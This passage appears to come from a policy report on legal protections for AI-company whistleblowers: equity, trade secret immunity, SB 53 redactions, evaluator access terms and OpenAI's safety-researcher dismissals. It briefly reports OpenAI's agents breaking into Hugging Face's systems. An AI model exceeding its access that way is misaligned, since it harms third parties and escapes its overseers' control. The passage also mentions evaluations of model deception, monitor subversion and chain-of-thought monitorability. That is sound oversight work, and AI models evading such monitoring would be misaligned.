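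Other forms of equity may be more likely than options to count as wages. The Court of Appeal distinguished *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), in which California's Supreme Court treated restricted stock as wages. Restricted stock is actual shares that the employee receives at once but can't freely sell, so its value can be worked out. However, the employer in *Schachter* had not disputed that restricted stock was wages, and the employee still lost because he had resigned before the shares vested and so had not earned them. OpenAI has paid staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and partly in profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of profits. Neither fits neatly into the categories that these two cases settled.

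A separate problem is that workers who win a retaliation case may not be compensated for unvested equity. Whistleblower laws often award back pay, the earnings a worker lost through an unlawful dismissal. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on whether this includes unvested equity as thin and contested, and say courts often treat such losses as speculative. They want Congress to list equity explicitly among the remedies.

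### Equity and leverage in 2026

The sums at stake have grown. Gitau and colleagues cite figures in which Anthropic engineers report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million across its roughly 4,000 staff, according to *Wall Street Journal* data cited in Calcalist's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*. Adjusted for inflation, that is about seven times what Google employees received before the company went public in 2004.

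Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said that this happened shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest, and that the company offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers. He refused. New staff at most technology companies have to wait a year before any equity vests. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). New employees who are dismissed early therefore lose somewhat less equity than they would have before.

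Some AI company employees can now sell their shares more easily. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* reports that Anthropic completed its second tender offer in April 2026 and that staff offered fewer shares than buyers wanted. Exclusion from a sale is a weak threat to people who would rather keep their shares. OpenAI announced in June that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, though it was reportedly considering a delay. Calcalist took its next tender offer as another sign that it was in no rush to list. Once a company is listed and the lock-up has ended, it can no longer use tender offers to decide which former employees can sell.

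*‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after a listing and lock-up. The morning after he announced his departure, he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell if they could. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, such a remark could have put his shares at risk. His case suggests that former employees can now criticise the company more freely, although Ho was talking about the share price, not safety.

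A listing would not protect unvested equity, which employees normally forfeit when they lose their jobs. If Anthropic dismissed an engineer on the median pay above one year into a four-year grant, the three unvested years would be worth roughly $735,000 to $950,000, assuming a steady share price.

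## Trade secret law and its exception for reports to government

A company can sue an employee for revealing a trade secret even if the employee has no equity left to lose. The claim doesn't depend on a contract, and the company can also sue outsiders who knowingly received the secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) let companies bring such claims under federal law. It also gave immunity to people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government in confidence.

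### What an owner must prove

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, treats actual secrecy as a separate element. It also includes facts an employee has memorised among the information that can qualify, so an employee who leaves without any documents still risks disclosing a trade secret.

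Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, and Littler says the DTSA essentially codifies the same rules. In California, the owner does not have to prove that others could not readily work out the information, but a defendant can argue that they could.

The owner must then prove misappropriation, meaning that the defendant obtained the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent while knowing of a duty to keep it secret. An employee who signed a confidentiality agreement and gives a secret to an outsider easily fits this description. A civil claim doesn't require a profit motive.

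Trade secret claims can fail for vagueness even after a jury has accepted them. In *Coda v. Goodyear*, a dispute over self-inflating tyres, jurors awarded Coda $64 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026). Coda's failings included not defining its alleged secrets specifically enough.

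California requires trade secret owners who sue under state law to identify the secrets before they can demand evidence from the other side. The Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2025 that this rule does not apply to federal claims (Robertson 2025, *US Ninth Circuit reins in California trade secret disclosure rule*). An AI company that sues a former employee under the DTSA may therefore be able to search the employee's files before it has to say exactly which secret it accuses the employee of taking.

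### Which safety information qualifies

No court seems to have ruled on whether AI safety findings are trade secrets. Applying the definition gives rough answers:

| Information | Trade secret? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Very likely | Rivals could copy them |
| Detailed test results | Sometimes | They can reveal what an unreleased model can do, or which methods fail |
| A known failure | The technical cause, possibly; the bare fact, probably not | Rivals can learn from the cause |
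| An incident | Usually not, apart from technical details | Outsiders may have seen it, and rivals can do little with the news |
| A breach of published policy | Very unlikely | Rivals learn nothing they can use |

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. They think a company's safety processes could be trade secrets if they give it a competitive advantage, but that a finding of substantial risk may not be one.

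Test results are the hardest case, because negative results can be valuable. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Act, lengthy research proving that a process does not work can be a trade secret. Experiments showing that a safety technique fails in large models, for example, could save a rival months of work.

A company might also argue that any bad result has economic value, since rivals would win customers if it came out. The jury instruction gives this argument some support, because it refers to people who could profit from "the disclosure or use" of the information. But a court would probably resist the argument, because it would make almost every embarrassing fact a trade secret.

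A safety finding and a trade secret are often in the same document. An evaluation report may state that a model helped testers plan a cyberattack, then list the prompts they used and describe how the company trained the model. An employee who describes the finding in their own words reveals much less than one who hands over the report, but is also less likely to be believed.

### Why companies write broad agreements

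The "reasonable measures" condition gives companies a reason to make everyone sign a broad confidentiality agreement. In November 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived an insurer's claim that a former technology chief and two shareholders had stolen its software. The lower court had thrown the claim out because it thought the insurer had done too little to keep the software secret. The Fourth Circuit judges had "no trouble concluding" that their contracts protected the software as confidential, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Revives Trade Secrets Claim Against Executive, Directors* (2025).

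A company that leaves information out of its confidentiality agreement may find years later that it can't protect that information. Listing too much carries little risk for the company under trade secret law, so its lawyers have good reason to include test results and incident reports along with the source code.

### Damages, seizure and prison

An owner who wins can get an injunction and damages for its losses and the defendant's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add punitive damages of up to twice that amount, plus legal fees, as JD Supra explains. An employee who caused $1 million in losses could therefore owe $3 million before fees. The largest awards have been against companies. Mondaq's *The DTSA Turns Ten* reports that a jury awarded Motorola about $765 million against a rival in 2020, and that the court later cut the award to $544 million.

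In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also order the seizure of property without first hearing from the person who holds it. The trade secret's owner has to show, among other things, that the person would evade an ordinary court order and that immediate, irreparable harm would occur without the seizure. A company might try this against someone about to publish a large set of internal files.

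Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime. Under the theft provision that follows *Economic espionage* in the U.S. Code, an individual faces up to ten years in prison for taking a secret if they intend to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intend or know that this will injure the owner. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI systems. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this offence against someone who only wants to warn the public, because that person does not intend anyone to benefit economically.

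The maximum rises to fifteen years, with a fine of up to $5 million, if the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. This provision does not require the benefit to be economic. A prosecution for warning a foreign regulator seems unlikely, but the wording is a reason to get legal advice before contacting one.

### The immunity, clause by clause

The whistleblower immunity in 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) protects individuals from civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade secret law. Individuals include contractors, whom AI companies often use for testing.

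The person must disclose the secret in confidence, either to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official. Before 2016, a narrower exception covered only reports to a government body with authority over the suspected violation. Congress dropped that condition, which helps AI employees because they often can't tell which agency is responsible. The immunity doesn't cover reports to foreign officials, such as those at the European Commission. An employee can consult any attorney before deciding whether to report anything.

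The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Because the violation need only be suspected, an employee who turns out to be wrong can still qualify. The word "solely" is a greater risk to employees, because people often have mixed motives. If an employee gives records to a lawyer partly to expose fraud and partly to negotiate better severance, the company will argue that the second motive disqualifies them.

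Someone may also include a trade secret in a court document if they file it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. A worker who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case. They must file any document containing the secret under seal and may not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

Any agreement with an employee or contractor that covers confidential information must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither faces a small penalty. It cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from a worker it failed to notify, but it can still win ordinary damages and an injunction.

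The immunity does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as breaking into files. It also covers only "disclosure", which leaves some doubt about whether it protects copying documents and taking them home. Troutman Pepper's *How Safe Is That Harbor?* (2019) describes a hypothetical employee who leaves with duffle bags of papers and thousands of downloaded files the day after the company opens an internal investigation. The right to show documents to a lawyer would be of little use if the company could sue the employee for copying them and taking them to the lawyer's office, but Congress did not explicitly protect those steps.

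The same firm advises companies to plan for the immunity. The first step in Troutman Pepper's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* is to keep trade secrets away from "would-be whistleblowers". A company cannot easily know in advance who they are, so in practice this means giving fewer people access. At an AI company, that could leave safety staff unable to check each other's work.

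### What the immunity leaves out

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so it doesn't cover a report about a danger that is legal. SB 53 has reduced this problem for the largest developers by requiring them to comply with their own published safety frameworks and barring them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a suspected breach of either duty is now reporting a suspected violation of law. But if a company honestly follows a weak framework and builds something dangerous, an employee may have no violation to report. SB 53 bars retaliation against some employees who report such dangers, but as a state law it can't widen a federal immunity.

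Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, while still forbidding public disclosure. They argue that companies exaggerate the threat to their secrets, since few whistleblowers have harmed a company by revealing them. That is weak evidence, because fear of a lawsuit may have deterred others.

Employees who give a trade secret to a journalist get no immunity, even if the secret is evidence of a crime. Publishers have more legal protection than their sources. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's internal documents, because an order against publication would have violated the First Amendment. The ruling does not protect an employee who broke a duty of secrecy by handing documents over.

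Outside evaluators such as METR are not government officials either. The statute allows disclosure to officials "directly or indirectly", so an employee could argue that an evaluator was only passing a report on to an agency. No court appears to have tested this argument, and it would not cover a report meant for the evaluator alone. If the company has agreed to share the information, there is no misappropriation, but any dispute would then be about exactly what the company agreed to. One precedent for more open access, cited by Wilson and colleagues, is the federal safety rule for plants that handle hazardous chemicals. It requires employers to share trade secrets with people investigating accidents or auditing compliance, but lets employers make them sign a confidentiality agreement.

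The immunity covers only trade secret claims, which may be its largest gap. A company can sue over the same documents for breach of contract or unlawful computer access, as xAI did with Xuechen Li, or for conversion (the wrongful taking of property). An employee with complete immunity under section 1833(b) could still have to defend against all of these claims. They would need a different protection against the contract claim, such as the public-policy defence or a whistleblower statute that overrides the agreement.

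### How courts have applied it

*Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016) was the first reported decision on the immunity, and the court ruled against the employee. Timothy Loftus had worked for Unum, a large insurer, since 1985 and was a director of disability insurance benefits. In September 2016 the company's lawyers interviewed him in an internal investigation of how Unum handled claims. Later that week he removed several boxes of documents and a laptop from the office after hours. He returned the laptop but gave the documents to his lawyer. The lawyer told Unum that the documents might be evidence in government inquiries and that Loftus wanted advice on whether the company was complying with a regulatory settlement.

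Unum sued, and Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case because of the immunity. The judge refused because a court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, and Unum's complaint did not establish what Loftus had taken, whether all of it had gone to his lawyer, or whether he had other plans for it. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court, destroy their copies and state under oath whether anyone else had received them. Loftus could not give the documents to any third party without the court's permission.

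Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, criticised the ruling in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). He argued that Congress had granted an immunity, which should end a case before the employee has to pay for a defence. If an employee swears that they gave documents only to a lawyer or an official, and only to investigate a suspected violation, the company should, he wrote, have to produce concrete evidence to the contrary. He also thought the order gave Unum an early look at a possible government investigation and appeared to stop Loftus from going to the authorities without the court's permission.

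Some lawyers on the whistleblowers' side were less alarmed. Virginia Qui Tam Law's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Litigation in Federal Courts* (2016) treated the case mainly as a reminder that whistleblowing "is not without risks". The judge's approach has some merit, because someone stealing documents for a competitor could also leave them with a lawyer and claim the immunity. But Menell's proposal would still let a company expose such a person with evidence, while the judge's approach makes an honest employee pay for litigation to prove their motive. According to PacerMonitor, the case closed in February 2017, four months after Unum filed it, so the question of Loftus's purpose never went to trial.

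Wendy Christian was the first employee to win a dismissal under the exception, in *Christian v. Lannett* (2018). Lannett fired her in 2015, and she sued for sex and disability discrimination. During the case she produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents that she had given to her lawyers, and Lannett countersued under the DTSA. The judge dismissed that claim because she had disclosed the documents to her lawyers under a court order, in a lawsuit about violations of law.

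Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First* (2018) attributes the different outcomes to who sued first. The judge could see from Christian's lawsuit why her lawyers needed the documents. Loftus had filed nothing, so the judge had only Unum's account. This suggests employees are safer if they file a complaint before the company does, although Christian also had the advantage of a court order. According to Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, a court has since also applied the immunity to a claim under state trade secret law, as the text of the statute requires.

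A ruling from August 2025 concerned the kind of contract claim that the immunity does not cover. UL, a product safety testing company, sued a man named Callington for breaching the confidentiality terms of his employment agreements by giving information to the media. He argued that enforcing those terms would violate public policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), the federal judge in Illinois accepted that whistleblowers may have some protection when they disclose information to an appropriate government authority, but held that this protection does not extend to disclosures to the media. Other judges don't have to follow one trial court's decision, but an AI company suing a press source would cite it.

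### Suits over departing AI staff

Federal courts received more than 1,500 trade secret cases in 2025, a record for the decade, according to JD Supra's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*. The prominent ones between AI companies have been about competition. In August 2025, xAI sued Li, who had planned to join OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Konduparty (2026) reports that xAI accused OpenAI of recruiting former employees to get the source code and technical knowledge behind the Grok chatbot.

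Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed only to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). She found no allegation that OpenAI had induced the theft of secrets or that the employees had used any in their new jobs (Brittain, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*, 2026). xAI tried again with a complaint centred on Li. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June, ruling that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

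The ruling protects companies that hire from their rivals more than it protects the people they hire. In Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, the litigator Sarah Tishler explains that xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets, and that downloaded files alone were not enough. An employee who sends a secret safety report to a newspaper has plainly disclosed it, so the lack of evidence that OpenAI received or used xAI's secrets would not help them.

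Neither xAI suit concerned a safety disclosure, and no leading AI company appears to have brought a public trade secret case over one. Such a suit would be awkward because the company would have to argue that the leaked report was valuable, which would imply that it was authentic. Dismissing the employee is quicker and draws less attention than suing. The threat of a suit can still keep people quiet, and such threats seldom become public.

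### What SB 53 lets companies withhold

Trade secrets also limit what companies themselves tell the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework if they and their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws.

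A company that redacts part of a document must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers might learn that a company removed part of its testing procedure to protect a trade secret, but they cannot check whether the passage contained one. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the rules, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

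The company's own staff can compare the two versions. An employee who thinks the company called a bad result a trade secret to hide it suspects a violation of SB 53. Telling the attorney general in confidence, solely to report that suspected violation, should qualify for the federal immunity.

Companies weren't sure how to apply these rules at first. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) listed trade secrets among the difficult questions they faced that November. Andrea Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that developers also hold other companies' secrets, such as licensed data, under confidentiality agreements. A developer may breach those agreements by redacting too little or violate SB 53 by redacting too much. She recommends writing an exception for safety disclosures into the agreements. She also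 notes that the right to redact applies only to published documents, so it presumably does not cover what a developer sends to the state alone.

San Francisco Public Press lists the right to redact among the changes that weakened the bill. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, which sponsored the bill, described redaction as a way to protect intellectual property while still requiring companies to publish. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had also warned that employees might reveal proprietary information. That concern helped narrow the bill's whistleblower protections.

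The state receives more than the public does, but it keeps most of it confidential. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public records law:

- reports of critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency
- companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally
- employees' reports under the law's whistleblower provisions

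The exemption covers each document as a whole, whether or not it contains a trade secret. The legislature reasoned that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

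From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for employee reports. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret. Because so few companies build models of this size, the two offices may have to keep their annual reports very general to avoid identifying a company.

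## Outside evaluators, information rules and dismissals

Companies show some outsiders information they keep from the public. The evaluator METR works under written agreements that specify what it may see and publish. A company also decides what its own staff may tell an evaluator. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026 had been METR's contact at the company.

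### What evaluators agree to

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December 2026, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and check how well the company's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any request for further access. It covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce.

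OpenAI also receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions, but it may not publish any results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

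Another evaluator, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. If readers know the evaluator had limited access, they can give a reassuring conclusion less weight, though they still won't have the missing evidence.

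Companies have good reason to read a report early, because they can correct mistakes and fix weaknesses before criminals learn of them. Security researchers often give software makers advance notice for the second reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Delaying publication does little harm if the finding is a bug, but it does more if the finding is a reason not to release the model and the company releases it before the report comes out.

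Evaluators also depend on the company's staff in ways that no agreement fully describes. They can't request a log they have never heard of, so someone inside has to tell them which records exist. Someone also has to explain what an odd result means and whom to ask about it. A cautious contact who answers only the literal question can leave evaluators understanding much less, without breaking any promise.

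### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

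METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of this, but readers could not examine the examples themselves.

The next month METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted information. METR was able to share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

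METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is much better than letting readers assume they have seen everything. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to weigh it. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but cannot check without seeing it.

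### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical point of contact. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, six days of access, and that critics thought this was too little. METR published a detailed report in late August.

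About a month later OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. In it they described their jobs and answered the accusations they had heard.

Korbak had worked on monitorability, or whether people can detect what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, and had helped find out why it had declined in the company's Astra models. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Wang, who had previously led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

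Korbak's account of his dismissal is the most relevant to evaluators. He said the company told him, orally and not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). OpenAI's head of safety told him that they no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, and the company was still developing its policies while it was under way. On this account, he was allowed to talk to METR, so the disagreement must concern what he told it or how.

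Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

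Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor. The letter defends his contacts with outsiders during this work, saying that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. It also says that he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported it. In his view, posted on X and quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

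All three denied leaking information to *The Information*, a technology news site, for an article on 1 September about new model designs that were supposedly harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

### What OpenAI answered

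OpenAI replied on X on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. A research leader made the same point in an internal memo and also praised the three for their contributions to safety.

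*OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson went slightly further and described a "pattern of misconduct" that extended beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that the sharing was part of the complaint. TechCrunch asked which policies the three researchers had broken and how OpenAI protects employees who raise concerns, but the company did not answer directly.

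OpenAI has not published the rules it relied on, the findings of its investigation or a description of the information involved. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers have not documented their side either. Their letter did not include Korbak's messages to METR, Wang's requests to IT or any note from a manager approving what Balesni shared. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), all three said the company gave them its reasons only orally, so there may be no dismissal letter to publish.

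The two sides contradict each other most directly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say parts of them were still being worked out that summer. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general ban on sharing sensitive material but no settled practice for a new kind of investigation. If so, the main question is whether anyone told Korbak where the limits were, and neither side has produced evidence on that.

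The evidence on motive is also mixed. All three had posted on X in September, either calling on AI companies to slow down or drawing attention to safety problems. The timing looks suspicious, but the letter mentions a petition for "pacing" AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. With so many employees sharing that opinion, it is less clear that the company punished these three for it, although it might have picked the most prominent supporters, such as Wang, who had coined the term.

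It also seems odd that OpenAI dismissed three people at about the same time for three different kinds of conduct. One innocent explanation is that investigators looking for the source of the September leak read messages and checked access records, and found unrelated breaches. But someone who wanted an excuse to remove three awkward employees could have carried out the same search.

### Two earlier dismissals

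OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on the team that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led, and was an ally of Sutskever, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also fired Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, on the same grounds.

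That June, Aschenbrenner gave his own account of his dismissal. Mowshowitz summarises it in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it is only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. He also said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity, and that the company reprimanded him for sharing it with the board after a serious security incident. According to him, OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on leaking.

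He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company had told him that he was dismissed instead of warned because of the security memo. OpenAI later told *The New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure. His defence resembles Balesni's two years later, since both men relied on their own judgement of what was safe to send out.

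OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 in a case that did not involve confidential information. She had opposed a planned version of ChatGPT that would produce erotic content, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety. Her dismissal followed within weeks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in February, according to Tech Brew (2026). OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that the decision was unrelated to anything she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", KFGO reported.

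| Dismissed | Safety concern or work | OpenAI's stated reason | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Memo to the board on weak security | Leaking | The document held nothing sensitive |
| Beiermeister, January 2026 | Opposed erotic content in ChatGPT | Sex discrimination | Denies it |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, autumn 2026 | Worked with evaluators or on limits for AI development | Mishandling sensitive information | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time |

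These cases don't establish that OpenAI retaliates against safety staff. Safety staff raise concerns all the time, so almost anyone dismissed from a safety team will have raised one recently. To judge whether there is a pattern, an outsider would need to know how many employees raised similar concerns and kept their jobs, and how many people elsewhere in the company were dismissed for similar breaches.

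### Punishment without a lawsuit

A company has to prove its case to win a trade secret suit, but it can dismiss an at-will employee without proving anything. It doesn't need a breach of policy, although citing one makes the decision easier to defend. The employee immediately loses their salary and any unvested equity, and colleagues soon hear about it.

A broad information policy makes it easy to find a reason to dismiss someone. If nearly everything unpublished counts as sensitive, people who work with evaluators will probably break the rules from time to time, often with their managers' knowledge. The company may overlook this for years and then dismiss one person for it. Its public statement that the person broke a rule is accurate, but the stated reason can still be a pretext if the company would have ignored the same breach by someone it liked better.

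Outsiders can't easily tell a justified dismissal from a pretextual one, because in both cases the company issues a short statement about policy violations and the employee denies wrongdoing. To judge, they would want to know what the rule said at the time of the disclosure, why the investigation began, whether a manager had approved the disclosure, and what happened to others who did the same. The company holds most of this evidence. A dismissed employee can usually obtain it only by bringing a claim, and if the case goes to arbitration, the public may never see it.

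The employee's confidentiality agreement makes this worse because it still applies after dismissal. Korbak's messages to METR might show that he was careful, but if they contain confidential details of the investigation, publishing them in his own defence could breach his agreement. METR knows what he sent, though its own terms may limit what it can reveal.

Proving that the stated reason for a dismissal was a pretext helps an employee only if the real reason was unlawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, said shortly after the dismissals that Californian law generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. If he is right, OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for sending METR a harmless message, and said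 so openly, without breaking any whistleblower law.

The three would have a better claim if they could link their dismissals to warnings they had given their managers. They would have to show that the warnings contributed to the decision to dismiss them, which is easier under the rules of proof in some finance laws. OpenAI could also argue that giving such warnings was part of their jobs.

Public authorities may be able to learn more than journalists. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models. What Korbak told METR about the break-in could well be relevant to that inquiry, even though the inquiry is not about employment. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and said he would demand an explanation,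 though a letter from one congressman does not oblige a company to disclose its personnel files.

### The case for strict information rules

An AI company can't safely let each researcher decide what outsiders may see. A specialist in model monitoring may not notice that a line about computing infrastructure would help a competitor or a hacker. Evaluators add to the risk because they work with rival developers. METR, for example, has recently examined both OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement to limit certain model designs also requires talks between competitors, and a company has good reason to control what its staff reveal in those talks.

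An exemption for safety staff would be hard to keep narrow. Their work requires access to unreleased models, security weaknesses and incident records, which are among the most sensitive things a company has. An executive's email is also sensitive because it may contain legal advice or complaints about colleagues. If Wang promptly reported the matter, as she says, that counts strongly in her favour, but few employers would treat it as trivial.

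Evaluators benefit when companies can trust them and the employees who deal with them. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". A company that fears leaks will probably show evaluators less. Bullock, who has argued for stronger whistleblower laws, said that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection, but added that this did not make the dismissals right.

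OpenAI also has reasons not to publish its evidence. Publishing it might reveal the same sensitive information again, expose employees who spoke to investigators, or lead the people OpenAI accused to sue for defamation. So the company's silence is not good evidence of a pretext.

But consistent rules protect a company from suspicion only if employees know them in advance and the company enforces them equally. OpenAI has said its policies were clear, but it has not shown the policies or how it treated comparable cases. It could allow an independent check without publishing anything sensitive. For example, the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, could review the dismissals and announce only its conclusion. Bot Mutiny noted in October that no outside review of either side's account had been reported.

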